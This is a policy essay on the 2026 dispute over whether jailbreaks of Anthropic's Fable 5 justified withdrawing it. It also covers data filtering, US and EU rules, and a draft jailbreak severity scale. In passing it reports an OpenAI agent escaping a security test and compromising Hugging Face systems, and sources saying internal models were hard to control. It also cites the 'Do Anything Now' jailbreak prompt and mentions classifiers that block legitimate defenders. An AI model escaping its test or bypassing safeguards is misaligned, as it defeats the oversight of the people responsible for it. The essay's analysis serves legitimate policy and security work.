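Developers of open-weight models publish their weights, so nobody needs to steal them. In July UK AISI reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If it stays near half a year, safeguards on a closed model can keep a given level of hacking ability from the public for about that long. After that, jailbreaking the closed model adds little to what an attacker can already do with an open one.

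### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous things by filtering its training data, so that a thief has nothing dangerous to unlock. Filtering may not remove much hacking skill, because a lot of it is ordinary programming and reasoning, which developers want to keep.

Filtering training data should work better when the danger comes from specialised facts that a model couldn't easily work out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological threats from language models' training data. The models' other abilities didn't suffer, and they still largely lacked the dangerous knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of the removed text. But they could still use such information when it was in the prompt.

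In October 2026 UK AISI published results for open-weight protein models, which work with biological sequences instead of ordinary language. It found filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). How long the protection lasts probably depends on how much suitable data and computing power an attacker has. A state able to steal a frontier model's weights would probably have plenty of both.

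Filtering also takes an ability away from everyone, including people with good reasons to use it. It couldn't have solved Anthropic's problem with Mythos 5, because the members of Project Glasswing want the model for its skill at finding flaws.

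## Where officials and engineers disagree, and where they use one word for different things

Because hacking skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming, a company that sells a very capable model to the public has to rely on safeguards. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic agreed that people could sometimes get around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials thought Anthropic had to close the gap Amazon had found or withdraw the model, but Anthropic thought it could keep selling the model because every rival product has gaps too.

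### The officials' argument

No official published the whole argument in one place, but their statements fit together like this:

1. Hacking ability at the level of Mythos 5 would threaten national security if the public had it.
2. Only safeguards separate Fable 5, which the public can use, from Mythos 5.
3. People can get around those safeguards.
4. Anthropic must therefore close the bypass or withdraw Fable 5.

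Much of the support for the claim about national security came from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that in April the company refused to release Mythos Preview publicly until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. On 4 June, five days before Fable 5 went on sale, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put Mythos in a category of "cyber weapons". Stassis's *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about such models.

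Critics of the order mostly accepted that these abilities are dangerous, but denied that only Anthropic's models had them. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) that a Prague company had reproduced the few Mythos hacking results that outsiders could verify. The company used a smaller, cheaper model with a better harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and directs its work. If the public can already get similar results elsewhere, a jailbroken Fable 5 adds less to the danger. The officials' premise is therefore more convincing as a claim that Fable 5 is some months ahead of other models than as a claim that it is uniquely dangerous.

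Anthropic agrees that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. The argument is weakest between the third and fourth steps, because a bypass doesn't by itself show that anyone reached Mythos-level ability. David Sacks treated a bypass as nearly the same as reaching that ability. Tom's Hardware reports his view that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. That is true, but the dispute was over whether Amazon's bypass did this.

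Amazon's experiment couldn't have settled whether Mythos-level skill was within the model's reach, because the researchers gave the model nothing that required it. According to Moussouris, in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, they used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offered the officials a better reply in *The Once And Future Fable #3*: a safety failure can be worrying even when it does little harm. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, its keeper should still worry that it got out. Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning for many safety failures, but thinks there was no such failure in this case.

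He proposed an experiment to check. Testers would get real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos had exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had not. Some would use Amazon's technique on Fable 5 without knowing where the flaw was, and others would use the weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the technique would have given no uplift on that task. A more skilled group might still do better, but the experiment would be more informative than Anthropic's retests, which gave weaker models tasks that Fable 5 had already completed.

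The officials may also have had evidence they didn't publish. According to 张's account for Wallstreetcn, the NSA concluded that users could get around Mythos's guardrails on chemistry and biology as well as cybersecurity. Nothing in Moussouris's description of the Amazon paper concerns chemistry or biology. Either the NSA had other results, which would make the officials' case much stronger, or it generalised from a few pieces of code.

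### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's reasoning in its statement of 12 June also has four steps:

1. No developer can currently rule out jailbreaks.
2. The jailbreak in question was narrow and gave no uplift.
3. A rule that withdrew models over such jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry.
4. Fable 5 should therefore stay on sale.

The claim that developers can't build perfect safeguards is well supported, but it is as good a reason to withhold a model as to tolerate its flaws. Suppose p is the chance that a jailbreak leads to a serious attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened, L is the damage from that attack, and B is the benefit of selling the model. On a simple expected-value calculation, release is worthwhile if B > pL, and the impossibility of perfect safeguards shows only that p is greater than zero.

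As an invented example, if L is $100 billion and p is 1 in 10,000, the expected damage is $10 million. If p is 1 in 20, it is $5 billion. A benefit of $1 billion would justify release at the lower probability but not the higher one. Anthropic had no perfect safeguards in April either, when it held Mythos back.

The claim that the jailbreak gave no uplift helps Anthropic's case more. If it is right, the officials had no reason to withdraw Fable 5 over this bypass, whatever they thought of jailbreaks in general. Anthropic's retests support the claim, but only for the tasks in Amazon's paper.

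If every new model were too dangerous to sell, halting all releases would be correct, so a rule isn't wrong just because it would halt them. Anthropic needed to show that a halt would do more harm than it prevented, but it didn't try to in its statement.

Anthropic may also have exaggerated the consequence. An administration official told Axios that only models at Mythos level or above would have to go through the government, and such a rule would not have affected most products. But Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. The rule would cover more American models as they reached that level, but it would not cover foreign ones.

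The two sides agreed on more than their public quarrel suggested. Anthropic wrote in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Mowshowitz thought the government's case was nonsense, but still believed that, for practical political reasons, Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued. A pause of a few days would have done little harm if Anthropic could have counted on a quick and fair review, but no such review existed in June.

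### The security specialists' case

The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* explains how a withdrawal harms defenders, a question Anthropic's statement left open. Alex Stamos organised the letter, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios. They wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but not uniquely good, and that defenders need such models to repair new software and decades of old code before adversaries find the flaws. They also wrote that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and that they suspected the Chinese government had better ones it hadn't disclosed.

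They also set conditions for any regulation, though some of them didn't want any. They wanted the rules to be supported by scientific evaluations and created through a democratic process. They wanted regulators to enforce the rules openly and fairly, give companies time to fix problems, and go no further than public safety requires. The order against Fable 5 met few of these conditions. Lutnick's department issued it without a public rule, on the day Anthropic says it first heard of a threat.

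Many of the signatories are well placed to judge whether the requests in Amazon's paper are ordinary defensive work. They know less about the danger Lutnick named in his letter, that foreign military intelligence might use the models. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues signed without having seen the paper and that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had. The 150 signatures therefore show how widely the profession shared a principle, but not that the signatories had reviewed the evidence.

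Moussouris herself is harder to dismiss, because she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. She also spent years working to fix an earlier export control. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its list. The wording was broad enough to cover people who report flaws and respond to break-ins, and she was in the US expert group that eventually negotiated exemptions for them.

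Officials described her to Axios as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on what Amazon's paper contains. A more relevant criticism is that she weighs benefits against risks from a defender's position. In Fortune's (2026) summary, she thinks Fable's value to defenders outweighs any risk of attackers using the technique. Someone responsible for a power grid whose software takes months to update might weigh the two differently.

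### "Jailbreak", "vulnerability" and "fix"

A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios, for *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic and the officials "just speak in different languages". The source was talking about politics and manners, and how the company hadn't learned to address this administration, but the remark also fits the technical vocabulary.

"Jailbreak" can mean any bypass of a safeguard or only a dangerous one. Amodei used the narrower sense on calls with officials. He argued that the bypass was not a "jailbreak" that would let people use the model without its guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026), which cites Politico. The same day, Anthropic publicly called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". An official who heard the first description and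 read the second could easily have thought the company was changing its story.

Mowshowitz wrote that there was no jailbreak, and Moussouris wrote that the behaviour was "not a guardrail bypass". They are wrong in the broad sense of "jailbreak", because Fable 5 gave help that Anthropic had meant its classifiers to block. Their stronger argument is that blocking this help was a mistake. Sacks made the opposite error when he inferred from the jailbreak's existence that it was serious.

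Anthropic had also used the word as a warning for years. According to The Decoder, Amodei said in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death" if someone got past a model's protections in science, technology and biology. Officials could fairly quote this back to him. Amodei could answer that he meant a jailbreak that exposes deadly knowledge, and nobody has shown that Amazon's did. But his remark didn't include "universal" or "with uplift", and an official who learned the word from it would not expect the company to call a jailbreak minor.

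"Vulnerability" caused a different confusion because people used it for flaws in two different things. When Anthropic wrote of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", it meant flaws in the code that Amazon's researchers had given to the model. A WIRED reporter whom Mowshowitz quotes wrote that Jassy had called Bessent about "the Anthropic Claude Fable 5 vulnerabilities", meaning flaws in Fable 5's safeguards. A hurried reader could take Anthropic's sentence as a claim that the flaw in its safeguards was minor. Anthropic did believe that, but its sentence was about the code.

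Even when officials and engineers both used "vulnerability" to mean a flaw in the model, the word made the model sound too much like ordinary software. A software vulnerability is usually in a specific place in the code. For example, a program might fail to check the length of a name before storing it, so a long name overwrites other data. Once a programmer adds the check, no name can cause that fault. A jailbreak exploits a tendency in the model, so there is usually no single line to correct, but more training or a new classifier can make jailbreaks succeed less often.

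Sacks's demand that Anthropic "fix" the jailbreak could therefore mean at least two things. Anthropic complied in the looser sense by training the new classifier, but could not have complied in the software sense. Moussouris wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence. This was too pessimistic about whether a fix was possible but right about the harm to legitimate use, since the classifier also interrupts ordinary programming more often. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

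The double meaning may explain part of the dispute over whether Anthropic refused to act. The source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's initial position was that it would do nothing because the issue wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic said it never refused to resolve the issue. When a company says it can't eliminate a problem and doesn't think this instance matters, the other side may hear a refusal. One of the sources could also be wrong.

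### "Safe" and "known risk"

Anthropic defined safety relative to other models, saying that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. Sacks used "safety" to talk about a company's priorities, accusing Anthropic of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". To the source who spoke to Axios, the remedy might be a change of attitude after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A model could meet any one of these standards and fail the others. For example, officials might feel reassured by a cooperative company whose model was easy to jailbreak.

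The open letter's signatories said that security work never reaches a point where a system is "fully safe". They were also thinking of hospitals and software firms. Withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept those models away from attackers, but it also left these organizations with weaker tools for finding their own flaws.

Knowing that any model can be jailbroken is different from knowing about a particular flaw in one model. An administration official accused Anthropic of knowing that a jailbreak could happen and releasing the model anyway. The Decoder replied that everyone who works closely with these models knows that people can hack them, so the accusation mostly exposes the government's ignorance. That reply addresses only the first kind of knowledge. A carmaker isn't expected to stop selling cars because it knows some will crash, but if it learns that the brake line leaks in one type of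 car, it has a duty to investigate and perhaps to recall that car.

At launch, Anthropic's knowledge was somewhere between these two. The company knew that jailbreaks exist and that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal one in brief testing. Amazon's report then gave it a specific technique to evaluate. The official's charge is weak if it means only that Anthropic knew jailbreaks exist, but it has some merit if it refers to UK AISI's result, though Anthropic had disclosed that result itself.

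Punishing a company for risks it has announced could also make other companies less likely to announce theirs. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models.

### A strict rule needs fewer experts

The officials' strictness makes more sense given how few people CAISI and the NSA had to track jailbreaks. According to 张, this shortage led the government to stop working out with Anthropic how serious the risk was and instead make the company responsible for the whole problem.

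There is a good case for putting the work on companies, which built the models, earn money from them and can see every layer of the safeguards. Michael made a similar argument when he spoke of the companies' responsibility. But deciding which jailbreaks matter also takes experts, and a government without enough of them will be tempted to treat every bypass as disqualifying, because that rule is much easier to apply. Companies would then have less reason to report any bypass, since even a harmless one would be disqualifying.

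The government did have some of the expertise. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI has the right specialists but lacks money, authority and influence, and that it had only a peripheral role in the decision on Fable 5.

Michael also gave a reason for delay that has little to do with jailbreaks. He said companies had agreed to give the government 30 days with a model before release, and that the government might use that time to find weaknesses in electricity grids and public hospitals. An official told Axios that Mythos-level models would need government review to make sure the national security apparatus was "hardened enough". By this reasoning, a model becomes safer to release as its likely targets become better defended, even if its safeguards stay the same.

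This makes the officials' anger at the launch easier to understand. Michael had publicly praised the companies, "even Anthropic", for accepting the 30 days, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 five days later. Anthropic says it had explicit approval, but a source close to the company told Axios only that officials knew the date and didn't object. Mowshowitz points out that the government had until 31 July to get its new testing process ready, so a company that waited for it would have had to hold its models back all summer.

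### Whether OpenAI got easier treatment

The charge of favouritism began with models already on sale. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* pointed out that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which had similar abilities to find and repair flaws. Officials answered that no other company's model exceeded the level set by Mythos. That answer is doubtful, because Schneier mentions a British group that found OpenAI's latest public model just as powerful as Mythos. But the group tested the spring version of Mythos, and Mythos 5 may have been better.

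GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July, offers a closer comparison.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials intervened | Three days after the public launch | Before the public launch |
| What testers had found | Amazon's narrow jailbreak, and UK AISI's partial progress towards a universal one | Universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of UK AISI's testing before launch |
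| How the company responded | Disputed that the finding mattered | Worked to block the specific jailbreaks that testers reported |
| What the government did | Imposed export controls | Asked for a limited release, then approved the model |

The government was more lenient with OpenAI if we consider only the jailbreaks. A rule that disqualified any model with a known bypass would have kept GPT-5.6 off the market longer than Fable 5. This assumes that US officials knew about UK AISI's results, which seems likely, though they haven't confirmed it.

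The difference looks more reasonable given how the companies behaved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), a source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic took its models offline. OpenAI also accepted a limited release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees was "not our preferred long term model". A government that wants early warning has some reason to go easier on a company that provides it.

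Nobody had published such a rule, though, and a company can't follow a rule it hasn't seen. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration had been openly hostile to Anthropic, and he asked Congress to pass a law with consistent standards. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, made that denial harder to accept by publicly mentioning the order alongside his department's break with Anthropic.

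Outsiders could judge the charge better if they could compare the government's test results for the two models. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent to the White House on 26 June, addresses reports that somebody had told CAISI to stop publishing such findings. Without those findings, the public record fits a preference for cooperative companies about as well as it fits a grudge. Either way, the uncertainty hurts businesses. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

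### The case for keeping a model back

In June, it was mainly officials who suggested that a company should withhold a model it couldn't fully protect. Some of the companies' own staff have since come to a similar view. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two in public, said the same month that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

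In November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest models, which were still unreleased, could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the debates inside the two companies. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

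The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or several hundred. Still, these employees can see test results that outsiders can't, and their employers lose money if a model stays unreleased. Their doubts weaken Anthropic's argument from June, because the employees agree that nobody can make the safeguards perfect but conclude that some models should stay inside the company.

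They also weaken the officials' assumption that withdrawing a model deals with the danger. According to Faisal, some sources said that the most advanced models were difficult or even impossible to control during internal testing. A company can also make constant use of a model it hasn't released. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff relied heavily on Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 for programming and other work. Anthropic said it had never meant to sell Model 2, so this isn't a case of a company withholding a product out of caution. But the internal use shows that keeping a model from customers prevents their jailbreaks while leaving the risks from theft and from the model's own behaviour.

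Withholding a model also protects the public only until someone else releases an equally able one. Schneier assumed in June that other leading models were at most a few months behind Fable 5 and that open models were less than a year behind. At best, he wrote, a ban briefly delays the problem, and the delay helps only if people use it to prepare. Michael's 30-day review would be one way to use that time, if the government had enough specialists to find weaknesses in power grids and hospitals and enough influence to get them fixed.

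At the start of September, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first give only trusted testers its most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic had separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in much the same way, which left the public version dependent on its safeguards.

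## Rules and severity scales that ask for less than perfection

No government has published a law, order or standard on model security that requires a model to be impossible to jailbreak. Most of these texts require "appropriate" or "adequate" protection without specifying how much protection is enough. The companies' draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks is more detailed.

### The US order, and the framework nobody has published

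President Trump signed his executive order on AI and cybersecurity ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the NSA and other agencies to build a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence.

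The order's requirement for "appropriate" protection covers only the models the government receives, which officials must guard against leaks and disloyal insiders. It doesn't specify how well a company's own safeguards must work. Two equally capable models would presumably get the same designation even if one had excellent safeguards and the other had none.

In *New AI Executive Order*, the lawyers Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) note that the White House abruptly pulled an earlier version of the order, and that the review period shrank from 90 days to 30. Companies can choose when and how to take part, but the lawyers warn that a company that declines could face criticism if its model later proves harmful.

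The administration finished the voluntary framework in August and decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks. According to a person familiar with the briefing, neither term is clearly defined. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. That would at least let testers examine the model's safeguards, which the order doesn't mention, along with the model itself. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

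There is good reason for secrecy here, since a published hacking test would show attackers what to practise. But secrecy also makes the result hard to use. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out that customers won't know which tests a model took or what counted as passing. In August, five Democratic senators asked how officials would classify models and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

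The NSA's part has grown since then. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime but approves of it.

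VandeHei doesn't name the rejected models or give reasons for the rejections, so outsiders can't tell what standard they failed. The one case he describes has little to do with jailbreaks. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because it feared China would steal it. Two days later the NSA disputed the reports of a pause and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). If VandeHei is right about the rejections, an officially voluntary scheme sometimes works like a licence. Companies also have reason to treat requests as orders, because they saw in June what export controls can do.

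### The audit bill

In July a bipartisan group of six House members proposed mandatory outside audits. The proposal came days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026).

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the most precise standard in any of these texts, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets it if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is B > pL, the calculation behind the dispute over Fable 5, with L limited to catastrophes. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. When the risk is that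 a model helps someone build a weapon, including a cyber weapon, the bill counts only help that "is not publicly available".

So the bill sets a version of the no-uplift standard with a very high threshold for harm. Even a universal jailbreak would be tolerable if it couldn't plausibly lead to a catastrophe, or if the model's benefits were large enough. Amazon's finding, as Anthropic described it, would be far below the threshold.

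The duties depend on a company's size over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework |
| Very large | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Also an assessment by a licensed verifier of whether its protections are adequate |

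The first kind of audit checks whether a company kept the promises in its existing framework. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of this industry body has published a framework in which reaching a certain level of capability triggers extra safeguards. However, a company that promised little would easily pass this kind of audit.

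The second kind is more demanding. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved fell short. It would keep the licence if it had found the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This gives verifiers a good reason to be strict, but also a reason to list every weakness they can think of, and a long list is less useful to a developer than a short one. Commerce itself would intervene only if a catastrophic risk were imminent, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients, which favours the bill.

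Under the bill, the term "critical safety incident" covers theft of or tampering with the weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A jailbreak alone does not qualify. I think this is a gap, because a regulator would want to hear early about a universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to do harm.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company asks governments for binding security requirements on developers, on the services that host models and on users, and says that "perfect" should not become "the enemy of good". LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Progress may be slow. Saxena (2026), in *11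 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that by mid-September none of the 11 other AI bills or parts of the same push that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

In July, Senator Mark Warner also proposed sending the most powerful models to the NSA for compulsory testing before release. Another July proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut a model down after it had taken a risky action its developer didn't intend. That bill deals with what happens after control fails, so a model could satisfy it and still be easy to jailbreak.

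### Europe, Britain and NIST

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for particular uses of AI and for the general-purpose models behind them. Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change how they behave.

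"Resilient" is weaker than "immune", because a resilient system can fail sometimes as long as it resists most attacks or recovers from them. The closest of the five standards is resistance up to a budget, but Article 15 doesn't specify the budget. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also fits prompt injection better than jailbreaks, because the person who jailbreaks a model is usually an authorised customer.

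Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which would include Fable 5. Developers must test them against attacks, reduce serious risks, and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the machines it runs on. The cybersecurity duty is mainly about theft. An accompanying voluntary code of practice deals with jailbreaks more directly. Under the code, safety measures should be robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, though how much pressure is again left to judgement.

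Britain published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI turned it into a set of baseline requirements that spring. Both list 13 principles, including "appropriate" testing, monitoring of the system's behaviour, regular security updates and a published way to report flaws. The principles describe steps to take rather than results to achieve, so a developer could follow them all conscientiously and still sell a model whose safeguards UK AISI can break within hours.

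The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets no pass mark in its report on adversarial machine learning, updated in March 2025. The report classifies the known attacks on AI and describes the defences against each, along with their limits. When NIST launched an earlier edition in January 2024, it warned that no foolproof defence existed. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the department already had this advice from its own specialists when it issued the June order.

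| Text | Binding? | Closest of the five standards |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June | No | None, because it measures what a model can do |
| US framework of August | No | Unknown |
| FRONTIER Act | If passed | No uplift, for catastrophes only |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk uses | Resistance up to an unstated budget |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for the most capable models | Resistance up to an unstated budget, mainly against theft |
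| UK code and ETSI requirements | No | None, because they prescribe a process |
| NIST report | No | None, but it advises against expecting perfect resistance |

Vague wording is useful in a law because a fixed number of hours or dollars would soon be out of date. But the words "appropriate" and "adequate" would not have helped anyone decide on 12 June whether Fable 5 had to go offline.

### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

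In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which addresses this problem. It rates individual jailbreaks rather than whole models, and it applies only to hacking. Jailbreaks that give access to a model's chemistry or biology skills would need a different scale.

Whoever scores a jailbreak rates it on four axes. Each corresponds roughly to one or two of the five standards.

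| Axis | Low score | High score | Related standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Output at an expert's level, or a large speed-up for experts | No uplift |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | No universal jailbreak |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Cap on the success rate |
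| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public | Resistance up to a budget |

Capability gain depends on whether the output helps an expert hacker or only a beginner. Ease of weaponization instead depends on how skilled someone must be at using language models to make the jailbreak work. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker still needs expertise to pick the few good answers out of many bad ones.

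The breadth score on the CJS scale counts only success within hacking, so it is narrower than what many people mean by "universal". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on many different requests, even in unrelated fields. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a prompt from ChatGPT's early days that worked on almost any subject.

The scorer adds the four results to get a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a CJS-4 is 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

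Adding the scores makes sense if each one works like a logarithm and the real danger of a jailbreak is its capability gain multiplied by its breadth, ease of use and availability. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the scores is then equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities.

Adding the scores fails when capability gain is zero, because the other three scores still count, whereas multiplying would make the total zero. A well-known, easy jailbreak that works on everything but gives attackers no new capability would still get a fairly high total. Anthropic's draft avoids this with a stop rule that ends scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0 if capability gain is zero. The other axes have no such rule, which seems right, because a narrow or secret jailbreak can still do damage.

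The scorer may raise the computed level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a weakness that will take a long time to fix, a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with another, and a single very dangerous output, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. The script that repeated a question and got one dangerous answer on the 7,000th attempt shows why this rule is needed. That jailbreak would score low on breadth and ease, even though no other tool would have supplied the answer.

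Amazon's finding would be a CJS-0 if Anthropic's retests are right, since weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. An official who thought the technique gave access to Mythos-level skills would score the capability gain as positive and go on to the other axes. Using the scale would not have settled that disagreement, but both sides would have seen that it was about capability gain, which an experiment could test.

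### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates the stop rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that a lot of Java software uses. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Two of the imagined cases take place in that month. In one, a jailbreak leads a model to discover Log4Shell when no other tool can find it, so the capability gain is high and the jailbreak is severe. In a further case, a jailbreak leads a present-day model to find the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the gain is zero and the level is CJS-0.

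Log4Shell is an easy example because it is now widely known. A harder case is a flaw that several public models could find but that nobody has yet asked them to look for. A jailbreak that finds this flaw counts as no capability gain over the available tools, yet the person who used it learns of an unrepaired flaw that the software's owner doesn't know about. The exception for severe outputs might not apply either, because it is meant for flaws that are hard to discover.

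Anthropic's answer is that Fable 5 should find and fix such flaws, because defenders gain more from knowing what to repair than attackers do. That is plausible where defenders are looking for flaws, but less reassuring for a small hospital whose software nobody has scanned.

### What CVSS does differently

Security staff already rate the severity of ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, with 9 or above counted as critical. The base score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, and how much it damages the secrecy, integrity or availability of a system. CVSS has a version of the stop rule, since a flaw that damages none of these three properties gets a score of 0, however easy it is to exploit.

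CVSS rates a software flaw, while the CJS scale rates the jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw. The CVSS base score excludes circumstances that change, such as whether attackers are using the flaw, and CVSS accounts for them separately. Base scores therefore stay comparable for years, and Log4Shell still has the 10.0 it got in 2021. A CJS level includes the changing circumstances, so it needs a date next to it.

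A jailbreak is harder to rate than a software flaw. Someone rating a flaw can install the affected version and reproduce the fault every time. A jailbreak may work on three attempts in ten, then on none after the company updates a classifier.

Experience with CVSS also suggests how a jailbreak severity scale is likely to be misused. Many organisations use CVSS scores to decide what to repair first, although a severe flaw that nobody attacks can matter less than a moderate one that criminals use daily. Specialists have since built other tools for that decision. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) takes the user through a series of questions to a recommended action. Jailbreaks will probably need something similar, because a rating such as "CJS-2" doesn't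 indicate how urgently a company should respond.

Still, a scale that lets a company call some jailbreaks minor is useful, because a company that treated them all as emergencies would keep tightening its classifiers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that many practitioners already find the classifiers get in the way of legitimate defensive work.

### Later versions and rivals

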